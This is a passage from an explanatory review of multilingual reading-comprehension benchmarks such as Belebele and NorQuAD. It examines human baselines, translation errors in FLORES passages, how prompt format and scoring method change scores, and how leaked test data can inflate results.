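Collecting more reference answers also raises human scores. In *TyDi QA*, Clark and colleagues compared one annotator with two others because a large pool of annotators in 11 languages would have cost too much. They warn that this may underestimate human performance when a question has several correct answers. In Natural Questions, an English test they cite, one person scored 57 F1 against five annotations, and pooling 25 annotators raised the estimate of human performance by around 15 points.

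None of these tests used the same items in several languages, so they can't show whether a question is equally hard for readers everywhere. The best design for that comes from outside the usual reading tests. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, recruited 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages. Each answered 40 yes/no questions, three times over, about scenarios of one or two sentences. One scenario is that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists who were native speakers adapted the English items. Three models got the same items and the same instruction to reply in one word, in 40 separate runs. Some of the results, in percent correct:

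| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages. The models matched them in two of the 36 model-language pairings, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. Japanese readers had no trouble with the Japanese questions, so the models' low scores there can't come from harder or badly translated questions. Belebele has no human scores to check this for 120 of its 122 language variants.

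The study's items all join two clauses in much the same way, so they test a narrow skill, and its models are older than the current ones. The researchers also replaced 39 participants who had left answers out, failed attention checks or responded unusually fast or slowly. This screening is sensible, but it raises the human score a little, and model runs are not screened in this way.

### Who counts as the human reader

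*NorEval* describes its baselines as an upper bound for models. A panel of specialists with master's degrees or higher may be reasonable for that purpose, but it poorly represents the average reader of Norwegian. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the models. None of the baselines for Belebele or NorQuAD comes close to meeting this standard.

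Native speakers aren't always reliable, either. In *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), native speakers and language learners labelled the same items in four kinds of task, one of them reading comprehension. The native speakers' majority vote was wrong on 19 of 120 questions (16%), and the learners' on 21.5. This suggests that attention and clear instructions matter about as much as fluency.

Pay probably affects people's scores too. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how human scores were obtained for well-known English tests. Workers on SQuAD's first version were paid 9 dollars an hour and advised to complete five questions in two minutes. Workers on ReCoRD, another reading test, were paid 3.60 dollars an hour. People had an 18% error rate on MultiRC, where each candidate answer is either true or false, but their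 pay is unknown.

### Claims that models read as well as people

By the time Declerck and colleagues wrote, the best systems had beaten the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 by 8.3 points. Given how the students on NorQuAD disagreed, this lead is easier to explain as skill in predicting spans than as better reading. The systems had trained on a large share of SQuAD's more than 100,000 questions, while the people had 24 seconds per question. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language tasks, the top systems beat people on six, but the people had often answered only 100 test items, while the systems had answered all of them.

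Some items also have errors in their answer keys that lower the scores of careful readers. One MultiRC question asks which factors change the motion of an object, and its key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader gives both the same answer and gets one wrong, while a system can get both right by picking up a chance pattern in the data.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman performance lack adequate grounds. They add that no one has shown the opposite, since that would need the same careful comparison. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found that they lacked the rigor and documentation needed to measure differences between people and models robustly.

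In *NorEval*, the best model scored 90.0 at placing commas and the volunteers scored 88.0, but the human figure rests on 50 sentence pairs and could easily be 9 points off. *NorEval* states that the result does not suggest human-level ability. The same caution should apply when models score below people. Mistral-Nemo-12B was 27 points behind people on Belebele and 15 behind on NorQuAD. After its developers trained it to follow instructions, it was 10 points behind on Belebele and 31 behind on NorQuAD. The training can hardly have made it both better and worse at reading Norwegian, so at least one of those gaps must come largely from how the model replied.

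The claim that models match people is best supported on the English part of Belebele. In *Bridging the Gap* (2024), GPT-4o scored 95.9% in English, inside the interval for the paper's four authors. Matching attentive specialists on short passages that state the answer outright is a real but narrow achievement. Belebele can't show that a model reads English better than people, because people score so close to the ceiling that a perfect model would beat them by only about two points, and that gap may come from careless mistakes or bad items.

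How well people do on most other variants is not yet known. GPT-4o scored 41.4% on a machine-translated version in Bambara, the West African language from which Belebele takes its name, which is 56 points below its 97.6% in English. Bambara speakers would struggle too if the translation is garbled, but no one seems to have published how they do on that text.

School exams may be the cheapest source of human scores. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), two models scored between 95% and 99% on reading questions from PISA, the international test for 15-year-olds, averaged over 43 languages. Large samples of students sit PISA in the language of their school, so their results on the same questions would give a far broader baseline than four authors or twelve volunteers, though only for teenagers.

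## Translation errors and comparison across languages

Scores on a parallel dataset are comparable between two languages only if the same question is equally hard in both. Bandarkar and colleagues write that Belebele poses an equivalent challenge in all languages, but they qualify this in their list of limitations. They left some errors in the FLORES passages uncorrected. These were rare in any one language but added up to a fair number across the 122 variants, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. The researchers and the translation company decided case by case how to word the questions around these errors. They add that in many cases no perfect translation exists and that translationese may change the nature of the task between languages.

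They don't report how many errors there were or in which languages, so the evidence has to come from other people's audits.

### An audit of the passages

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, checked four languages in FLORES+, the current name of the FLORES dataset. For each language, one native speaker fluent in English compared the first 50 sentences of the development set, one of the dataset's two public parts, with the English originals.

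| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with a critical error | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

A critical translation error distorts a sentence so badly that the reader loses the message. For example, in one English sentence, the police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up. The translation into Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, reads as an instruction to move sideways and organise the houses that blocked the way. A fluent Jinghpaw reader couldn't use that sentence to answer a test question about why the police wanted the protesters to move.

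The FLORES team required a quality score of 90 but didn't publish the formula in detail. Taguchi and colleagues therefore wrote their own, which gives a sentence three points if it is correct, two if it has a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one. The score is the percentage of possible points. They also tried a more lenient formula that weighs errors against the number of words, which gave Asante Twi 94 and the other three languages between 71 and 86. Asante Twi therefore misses the 90 mark only under the stricter formula, while the other three miss it under both.

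The audit is small, and nobody knows whether a second annotator would have agreed with the first. The 50 consecutive sentences probably come from only about a dozen articles. The Japanese counts are also hard to reconcile, since the annotator found 34 of the 50 sentences correct but marked untranslated text 25 times. In South Azerbaijani the most common fault was spelling, often a missing invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Such errors would probably rarely stop anyone from understanding a passage. The Jinghpaw result is harder to dismiss, because the annotator found mistranslations in 22 sentences and missing information in 20.

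Japanese and Jinghpaw are both in Belebele, and the audited sentences are almost certainly in its passages. Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *2M-BELEBELE*, who added recorded speech to the test, count 2,000 FLORES sentences in the 488 passages, none of them from the hidden test set. The two public sets have 2,009 sentences together, so only a handful of the 50 can be missing. (The audit used a release from November 2024, and Belebele copied its passages earlier, so a few sentences may have changed in between.)

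A rough calculation shows what this could do to a Belebele score. Suppose that each question depends on one sentence of the passage, and that a critical error in that sentence forces even a perfect reader to guess among the four options. With critical errors in 26% of the sentences, the best possible score would be

100 − 26 × 0.75 = 80.5

Critical errors appeared in 13 of only 50 sentences, so their true share could be anywhere from 14% to 38%, and a perfect reader's score anywhere from about 90% down to 72%. Both assumptions are crude, because some questions draw on several sentences, and the translators could see the English question and may have kept it answerable. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a model that scores 60% in Jinghpaw is about 20 points below what a perfect reader could get, rather than the 40 points that a maximum of 100% would imply.

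### Corrections in four African languages

Volunteers who were native speakers went through the public FLORES sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu, all of them Belebele languages. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* reports how many sentences needed at least one correction:

| Language | Development set (997 sentences) | Second public set (1,012 sentences) |
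|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not reported | 8.2% |

Many of the corrected errors are misspellings, spacing mistakes or unnecessary English loanwords, which probably make little difference to a reader. Others change the meaning. The Hausa version translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood as ordinary words for "planned" and "parents". In Northern Sotho, a sentence about a Caesarean section implied that a girl called Nadia was both the baby and the patient.

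The two Hausa figures are so far apart that they can hardly measure the same thing. Different translators may have worked on the two sets, or the volunteers may have been stricter with the first. The second explanation fits the paper's edit counts. In the Hausa sentences they corrected, the volunteers made 40 edits per 100 words in the second set, compared with 19 in the development set, which may mean that they corrected only the worst sentences in the second set.

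The volunteers also suspected that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated, because several wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate. This matters for Belebele because it reuses the passages, though its makers used no machine translation themselves.

Users of FLORES have complained that its Mesopotamian, Najdi and Moroccan Arabic versions are nearly identical to Standard Arabic. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes how FLORES grew to 200 languages, reports that translators for some variants adapted the Standard Arabic text instead of starting from English, which probably explains the similarity. A high Belebele score in one of these variants may therefore mainly show that a model can read Standard Arabic.

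### Mistakes in the questions and options

Audits of FLORES cover only the passages. The best evidence on the questions and answer options, which the translators wrote for Belebele, comes from Icelandic. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues drew 90 of the 900 Icelandic items at random. Three of the researchers, all trained in both linguistics and language technology, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The team was surprised at how few were valid.

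In one item, all the options are countries or similar places, and the correct answer is Turkey. The Icelandic version uses "kalkúnn", the bird, instead of "Tyrkland", the country. Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that no fluent translator would make this mistake. They believe the Icelandic translators used machine translation at least some of the time, although Bandarkar and colleagues wrote that they had relied only on human experts.

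An Icelander who reads the options literally will reject the right answer. A model that knows much more English than Icelandic may do better, because it can connect both words with the English "turkey". An error like this can therefore lower the score of a good reader of Icelandic more than that of a model that relies on English.

The Icelandic audit has weaknesses too. The three annotators agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the label for severe flaws covered both wrong answers and clumsy wording. Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still understand a clumsily worded item and answer it correctly.

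Some translation errors make an item impossible to answer correctly. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied how models fail at mathematical word problems in 11 languages. The model used as a judge found one kind of reasoning failure far more often than native speakers did, and much of the excess came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost an essential clause. The models were solving a different problem from the one the reference answer belonged to, and the judge recorded the mismatch as a reasoning failure. A reading test would have the same problem if a translator dropped the sentence that contained the answer.

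A translation can also make an item too easy. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) gives an example in which translating the question and answers separately gives away the correct answer through grammatical gender. In German, for instance, if a question ends in "eine" and only one of the four options is a feminine noun, anyone who knows the grammar can choose it without reading the passage. Belebele's translators could see the whole item, which should make this rarer.

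### What an error costs

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how many points translation errors take off a model's score. They used English tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Several language models marked the errors in a sample of the translations. Eight other models had answered each item in both English and translation. The researchers compared the models' results on translations with and without errors, allowing for whether each model had answered the item correctly in English.

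A marked error went with accuracy 6 to 8 points lower. When the researchers looked only at items that a model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. The overall loss depends on how common errors are. GPT-5.2, the model whose markings agreed best with those of professional translators, found at least one error in 63% of the cases, at a cost of 6.76 points each:

0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points

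The models' ranking barely changed when the researchers estimated what each would have scored without the translation errors. A ranking of models in one language can therefore be sound even if the translation is poor. Translation errors are more likely to distort a comparison of one model's scores in two languages, because one translation may have many more errors than the other.

These figures don't carry over directly to Belebele. They come from machine translation and from items without a reading passage, where an error is more likely to affect something essential than in a four-sentence passage. They are also correlations, and a sentence that is hard to translate may be hard to understand in the other language even when the translation is right. The error marking is imprecise, since GPT-5.2 and the professional translators often disagreed on where the errors were. Still, Thellmann and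 colleagues list some errors that clearly could change the answer. In Danish, the distance a car needs to stop became the time it needs, and in Slovenian, feet became metres, which made the calculation wrong.

### The same questions in two translations

One experiment did use Belebele. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same 100 items in English, in Belebele's human translation and in a new translation by a language model. (The 25 are models that developers have fine-tuned to return a probability for each answer option.) In English they averaged 98.8%. Over 13 other languages, they averaged 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the new ones. The table shows some of the languages:

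| Language | Human translation | Translation by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spanish | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Swahili | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Thai | 90.4 | 97.8 |
| Hindi | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Tamil | 83.5 | 92.6 |

The new translation gave higher scores in all 13 languages, and the difference was statistically significant in six. With the same models and questions, replacing the translation removed an average of about three quarters of the gap between English and the other languages.

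Belebele's human translations may contain errors that the language model avoided, in which case they make models look worse than they are. Du and colleagues instead favour the explanation that a language model's translation stays closer to the English wording and so suits these models better than text written by people. If so, the new version overstates how well models read ordinary Tamil or Thai, and the human version is the fairer test.

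Results on their second dataset, XNLI, slightly favour this alternative. XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another and has its own human translations, and the models again scored higher on the new version in all ten languages. A general advantage of machine wording would explain both results. But both sets of human translations could also contain errors, and the experiment can't distinguish the two causes. A Tamil speaker could start to tell them apart by reading the 100 items in both versions.

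For Tamil, the gap to English is 15 points or 6, depending on who did the translation. The 6-point gap is probably better evidence of a weakness in the models, since it remains in the translation on which they score highest. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 100 items.

### A weak model or a bad translation

A low score in one language has at least two possible causes, and the score alone can't separate them. Scores from a stronger model help, because if any model can answer most of the questions in a translation, the translation can't be too bad to answer from. *Bridging the Gap* allows this comparison, although on machine-translated versions of Belebele. In percent correct:

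| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 86.0 | 35.1 | 42.0 |
| Igbo | 81.4 | 32.0 | 45.3 |
| Amharic | 76.8 | 32.4 | 33.9 |
| Bambara | 41.4 | 30.4 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o answered 86% of the isiZulu questions correctly, so GPT-3.5's score of 35% on the same text must come mostly from its weak isiZulu. In Bambara, no model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, so comparing models doesn't show whether the low scores come from the text or from the models.

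Some of the 86% may come from questions that GPT-4o could have answered without the passage, and its answers to those questions are not evidence that the passage is readable.

### Topics from the English-speaking world

Even a flawless translation can leave an item harder in one language because of the passage's subject matter. The FLORES sentences were originally written in English, and the annotators in the audit by Taguchi and colleagues found many of them specialised and tied to English-speaking countries. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no widely accepted word for a net point in tennis, a goal in soccer or a pit stop in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for spring, because the region where people speak it doesn't have four seasons. Technical vocabulary was also a problem in widely spoken languages. For example, the Japanese annotator didn't know what a co-driver was.

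A translator who meets such a gap has to borrow the English word, invent one or explain the idea in a phrase. Any of these can make the Jinghpaw passage harder to read than the English one. The difficulty may be smaller for a model, which has probably read a great deal about tennis and motor racing in English and can fill in what the Jinghpaw sentence leaves unclear. A model that knows little Jinghpaw can therefore do unusually well on a passage that Jinghpaw readers find unusually hard.

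Names could help such a model too. They often stay the same across languages that use the Latin alphabet, so the model can find the right sentence by matching a name like "Trafalgar Square" in the question and the passage. To show how many names FLORES contains, Taguchi and colleagues scored fake translations made up only of the names in the English sentence and some filler. These still earned translation scores above zero.

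Their other experiment suggests that FLORES differs a lot from what people normally write in Jinghpaw. They trained translation programs on good, natural Jinghpaw texts, and the programs did badly on FLORES+ but much better on the researchers' own test set from outside FLORES. A Belebele score in Jinghpaw may likewise be a poor guide to how well a model reads the letters, stories or local news that Jinghpaw speakers write.

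Bandarkar and colleagues note that Belebele doesn't capture features specific to a language or culture, such as levels of formality. They accepted this limit deliberately, putting comparability first.

### How school tests find the odd items

International school tests have the same problem because students in dozens of countries answer translations of the same questions. Their designers look for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. If French and Finnish students do equally well on the rest of a test, but 80% of the French students and only 40% of the Finnish students answer one question correctly, the Finnish version probably contains a confusing word or covers a topic unfamiliar in Finland. In a 1999 study of translated aptitude tests, Avi Allalouf and colleagues traced such differences to changes in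 linguistic difficulty, item format and cultural familiarity.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the idea to language models. They treated about a hundred models as the students, and their simplest formula gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. They then compared each language with English in three steps:

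1. They estimated the difficulty of every item separately in each language.
2. They picked the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages and used them as anchors to line up the two scales. This takes out the part of the difference that affects the whole language, such as the models' weaker Swahili.
3. For each other item, they tested whether the remaining shift in difficulty was larger than chance would explain.

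In a set of mathematical word problems, an average of 48% of the tested items had shifted in difficulty relative to English. The average shift was 1.14 units of difficulty. If an item is 1.14 units harder in Swahili, a model with a 50% chance of solving it in English has a 24% chance in Swahili, after allowing for its weaker Swahili overall. On Global MMLU, a translated test of school and college knowledge, an average of 32% of the tested items had shifted, but the figure for Swahili was 69%.

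The difficulty ranking was more stable for science and medicine than for subjects such as business and the humanities. This fits the suspicion that content tied to one culture carries over less well to other languages. Belebele's news and travel passages are probably closer to business and the humanities.

No one seems to have published an analysis of this kind for Belebele. Its 900 items are the same in every language and researchers have tested many models on it, so anyone who has the models' answers to each question could do the analysis without new annotation. It should find items like the Icelandic question about Turkey, since models that choose the right country in Danish and Norwegian would often choose the wrong one in Icelandic.

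The method misses translation problems that make every passage in a language equally awkward, because no item stands out and the models seem to read that language badly. When the test-takers are models, it can also flag a perfectly translated item because its key word was rare in their training data. A native speaker would have to read the flagged items to tell whether the translation was at fault. If a quarter of Belebele's 900 items were set aside as anchors, a rate like Global MMLU's would flag about 215 of the remaining 675 in each language.

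## Effects of prompt format, scoring method and leaked test data

Even a well-translated item can give a misleadingly low score if the testing program collects the model's answer badly. Leaked test data can raise a model's score by letting it answer correctly without reading the passage.

### Three ways to collect an answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A testing program can turn these probabilities into an answer in three ways:

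- **Option letter:** The prompt labels the options A to D, and the program picks the letter with the highest probability.
- **Option text:** The program computes how probable the full wording of each option is as a continuation of the prompt, and picks the most probable.
- **Free generation:** The model writes a reply, and the program searches it for a letter or compares it with the reference answer.

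The first method works only if the model has learned to connect a letter with the option it stands for. The second tends to favor short options, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words. In the ferry example, suppose a model gives the two words of "by bus" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and each word of "on foot over the ice" a probability of 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.03, so the correct answer, "by bus", scores higher. To correct for length, many programs divide the logarithm of the product by the number of characters. The scores are then −0.47 for "by bus" and −0.17 for "on foot over the ice", so the wrong answer scores higher.

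*Arkios* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports this effect for a small model on ARC, the English science test. Dividing each answer's score by its length lowered accuracy on the easy questions from 68.5% to 64.2% when the prompt contained no solved examples. On the hard questions, with 25 examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.7%.

Free generation comes closest to how people use chat models, but its scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. Bandarkar and colleagues mixed scoring methods in one table of Belebele results, taking the most probable answer from models given five solved examples but having chat models write out the letter of their answer.

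### A small model at chance in two languages

Arkios is a model with about a billion parameters that Regmi and colleagues trained on English and Nepali. They had about 80 times as much distinct English text as Nepali. They ran all 900 Belebele questions in both languages, scoring by letter and by option text:

| Scored by | Nepali | English |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Option text | 30.6% | 38.7% |

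When scored by answer letter, the model was at chance on the same questions in both Nepali and English, its stronger language, so the cause had to be something the two runs shared. Without the English run, the Nepali score could be mistaken for an inability to read Nepali. When the program compared the answer texts instead, both scores rose above chance. Regmi and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't follow the A/B/C/D convention in either language, and they recommend running an English control whenever researchers test a small model in another language.

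The control takes little effort and is worth copying, but it can reveal only faults that affect both languages. Suppose a model scores 60% in English and 25% in Nepali when it answers by letter. It may be unable to read Nepali, or it may have learned the letter convention only from English exams. Changing the scoring method in Nepali would help to distinguish these explanations, as would giving the Nepali passage with an English question and options.

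Regmi and colleagues also describe the higher scores as genuine comprehension, which goes further than their evidence. A model that scores option texts may favour phrases that resemble the passage, whether or not they answer the question. Bandarkar and colleagues' word-counting program scored 28% on the English questions. The English score of 38.7% is well above that, but the Nepali score of 30.6% is less than two standard errors above it.

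### Five prompts for the same questions

*NorEval* has five Norwegian prompts for Belebele. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *Small Languages, Big Models*, published the score for each one. They created NorMistral-11B by continuing the training of Mistral-Nemo-12B, mostly on Norwegian and other Nordic text. The table shows four of their eight models, tested in Bokmål without solved examples:

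| Prompt | Scored by | Mistral-Nemo-12B | NorMistral-11B | NorMistral-7B | NorGPT-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passage, question, lettered options, "Answer:" | letter | 60.6 | 45.2 | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| B: passage, question, plain list of options, "Answer:" | text | 62.8 | 56.7 | 37.4 | 26.8 |
| C: question, lettered options, "Answer:" | letter | 38.1 | 32.6 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| D: question, then passage, plain list, "Answer:" | text | 28.4 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 25.7 |
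| E: passage, question, lettered options, "Is the right answer A, B, C or D?" | letter | 27.0 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 22.9 |

Mistral-Nemo-12B's Norwegian reading-comprehension score ranges from barely above chance to fairly good, depending on the prompt. The scoring method explains only part of this variation, since prompts B and D both use option text and their scores differ by 34 points. NorMistral-7B scores at chance in four of the five rows, and a researcher who had used only prompt A would have dismissed it.

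Prompt C, as *NorEval* prints it, contains no passage. A Nynorsk prompt for NorCommonsenseQA, which has no passages, has nearly the same wording, so someone may have copied it by mistake into the paper or the evaluation code. If the code used it too, row C is an accidental ablation of Belebele and an exception to the lack of published ones. Mistral-Nemo-12B would then have answered 38.1% of the questions correctly without the passage. By the correction formula from the section on ablations, reading the passage in prompt A would have let it solve 36% of the remaining questions. The evaluation code is public, so it is easy to check which prompt was used.

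*NorEval* reports only each model's best score over the five prompts, so that an unlucky wording doesn't lower a good model's score. That is reasonable, but the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. A model that guesses on every question should average 25% on each prompt, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the best of five independent tries should be about 26.7%. NorGPT-3B's best is 26.8%, about what guessing would produce. Taking the best score also hides how much a result depends on the prompt. Mistral-Nemo-12B's 62.8% falls to 43.4% when averaged over all five prompts.

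### The order of the options

Six of the eight models scored between 22.8% and 23.0% with prompt E, and three of them scored exactly 22.8%. Scores from independent random guessing would vary more. The most likely explanation is that these models chose the same letter almost every time, and that this letter is correct for about 205 of the 900 questions. If so, their scores depend on how often the test's makers put the right answer under that letter.

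Solved examples in the prompt can cause a similar bias. *NorEval* draws its examples at random and warns that this can lead models to favor certain labels. For example, if both solved examples have the answer B, a weak model may choose B again.

Researchers can detect such preferences by asking every question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always answers A then scores 100% when the right answer is A and 0% otherwise, which is 25% overall. On Belebele, this would take 3,600 prompts per language. It would also show how many questions a model gets right in all four orders, which is better evidence of reading than a single correct answer.

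### Instructions in the language of the test

Bandarkar and colleagues normally gave chat models instructions in English, even when the passage was in another language. When they machine-translated the instructions for the largest Llama 2 Chat model, its average score fell from 44.9% to 38.7% over the languages they tested. It scored below chance in around 25 of them, mostly languages in which it already did badly.

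A model that doesn't understand a passage but still replies with a letter should score about 25% by guessing. A score clearly below that suggests that the replies were unusable, probably because the model didn't understand what it was supposed to write. In the other languages, translating the instructions had mixed results. It helped most in the languages with the best scores, and the share of languages at 70% or above rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. English instructions are safer for languages a model handles poorly, but they may understate what it can do in languages it handles well.

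### Llama 3 in Chinese

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, the paper reports 23.1% in Chinese on MMMLU, a translated test of school and college knowledge. On Belebele, it reports 76.5% and 81.2% for the same model in Chinese, presumably for the simplified and traditional scripts.

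Zhou and colleagues attribute the low figure to a collapse of the model's ability in Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with the Belebele results. MMMLU is harder than Belebele, and the model's English score is also lower on it (61.2%, against 87.8%). But the model scored 43.0% in Japanese and 42.5% in Korean on MMMLU, although its Belebele scores in these languages (66.5% and 77.8%) were no better overall than in Chinese.

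The paper's confidence figures suggest a problem with the scoring. The paper defines confidence as the highest of the four options' probabilities, which add up to 100%, so it can never be below 25%. Yet the average confidence in Chinese is 23.2%, so the program must have used something other than the four options' shares. A formula later in the paper takes the most probable token from the whole vocabulary. If the program did this too, a model would get no credit for ranking the right letter above the other three whenever a token outside the four letters was more probable.

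The same fault would explain the paper's implausibly low Belebele scores of 0.2% in Armenian, 0.8% in Burmese and 1.5% in Georgian. Each score is based on 400 questions, so the model got one Armenian question right, while random guessing would get about 100. These scores are almost useless as a measure of how well Llama 3 reads the three languages, and they lower any average that includes them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three scoring methods for this model on MMMLU:

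| Scored by | English | Average of the other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 61.2 | 41.5 | 19.7 |
| Option text | 39.5 | 31.4 | 8.1 |
| Generated reply | 40.5 | 27.0 | 13.5 |

The letter scores come from 1,000 questions per language and the others from 200, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the margin of error on 200 questions is about 7 points, too small to explain the 20-point drop in English. English was ahead with every method, but its lead ranged from 8 to 20 points. The letter method gave the highest scores here, the reverse of the Arkios result, so neither method is better for every model.

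### Scoring generated answers on NorQuAD

NorQuAD has no answer options to compare, so the model has to write its answer. For models without instruction training, *NorEval* selects the most probable token at each step.

Samuel and colleagues show how much the result depends on preparation, using the same model, NorMistral-11B:

| Preparation | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No solved example | 33.5% | 59.7 |
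| One solved example | 55.3% | 76.7 |
| Eight solved examples | 60.8% | 79.6 |
| Fine-tuned on NorQuAD | 80.3% | 92.2 |

Most of the 22 points that one example adds to exact match must come from showing the model what an answer should look like, since a single example can't teach it Norwegian. The wording of the prompt matters less once there is an example. Without one, NorMistral-11B scored 37.9% on exact match with the prompt "Answer the following" and 16.5% with "How can one answer the question", which invites an explanation. With one example, it scored 53.0% and 50.6%.

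The fine-tuned version exceeds the human baseline that Samuel and colleagues cite, which is 78.1% exact match and 91.1 F1. It may have learned the two annotators' marking habits, become a better reader, or both, and it is unclear from the scores which of these happened.

The scoring method also helps to explain why instruction training moved Mistral-Nemo-12B closer to human performance on Belebele and further from it on NorQuAD. Belebele scoring only compares probabilities, so a model's wordiness doesn't affect its score, but on NorQuAD every surplus word lowers F1. *NorEval* includes a manual analysis of 100 replies from instruction-trained models on idioms, grammar correction and translation. The main problem was redundant text in 26% of the replies, a switch to another language in 23%, and a wrong answer despite understanding the task in 13%. Redundant text and language switches would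 also lower F1 on NorQuAD.

A more lenient rule would avoid some of these errors. On MKQA, a set of open questions in several languages, Zhou and colleagues accepted a reply if it contained a stored answer or if a stored answer contained it. That rule would accept both students' answers about Miklós Horthy, but it would also wrongly accept a reply consisting only of "som" (as).

### How test data can leak

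Test data leaks when test passages, questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Belebele's English passages and NorQuAD's Wikipedia passages come from public websites, so a model trained on web text has probably seen many of them. Having seen the passages mostly helps a model recall facts. Leaked questions with their answers are a bigger problem, because the model can then reproduce the answer without reading the passage. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledged that publishing Belebele could lead to its questions ending up in training data, but judged open access more valuable.

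Translation data is a third route for leaks. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, had been fine-tuned to translate with FLORES-200, the source of all Belebele's passages, so it had seen the passages but not the questions. It averaged 43.2% on Belebele, against 34.4% for the Llama 2 Chat model of about the same size. Bandarkar and colleagues reported the result but left it out of their analysis as unfair. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because BLOOMZ had also trained on far more languages. For GPT-3.5, whose training data is secret, they had to assume that it hadn't trained on FLORES.

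NorQuAD questions can leak in a less obvious way. EuroEval's enlarged test set includes questions from NorQuAD's original training portion, so a developer who trains a model on that portion, as its makers intended, exposes the model to some of EuroEval's test questions without breaking any rule.

The effect on a score is easy to estimate. If a model has memorised a share L of the answers and would otherwise score s, then

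observed score = L + (1 − L) × s

If a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it scores 64%. Belebele asks the same questions in every language, so a question memorised in English could also help in other languages, but only where the model reads well enough to recognise it. Leakage would then widen the gap between the model's strong and weak languages.

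### Looking for leakage

Samuel and colleagues suggest that leaked data may explain Mistral-Nemo-12B's high Belebele score. Their continued training lowered the score from 62.8% to 56.7%, while scores on two tests written for Norwegian rose by 14 and 16 points. Memorisation should produce this pattern, since new training can overwrite memorised answers. According to the formula, a leak of 14% of the questions would account for the whole drop. But the continued training may also have made the model worse at handling multiple-choice prompts. Its score fell by 15 points with prompt A, far more than with prompt B, and forgetting leaked answers wouldn't by itself explain why the drop depended on the prompt's layout.

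If Prompt C really lacked the passage, its score gives a rough check on how much of the test leaked. A model that knows some of the answers and guesses the rest would need to know 17.5% of them to score 38.1%. That 17.5% would include any answers the model could work out from general knowledge, so a leak of 14% is just possible but leaves little room for educated guesses. A leak of half the test looks very unlikely, unless the prompt stopped the model from showing what it remembered.

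There are several more direct ways to look:

- **Search the training data for the test items.** This works only when developers publish the data. Samuel and colleagues did so for NorMistral's Norwegian training, but nobody outside Mistral can search what the original model learned from.
- **Measure how predictable the test text is to the model.** If a model finds Belebele's questions much easier to predict than new questions of the same kind, it has probably seen them. *NorEval* leaves methods of this type to future work.
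- **Change the surface of the items.** A model that remembers "the answer is C" will keep choosing C after someone reorders the options, and a model that remembers the wording will do worse on a paraphrase.

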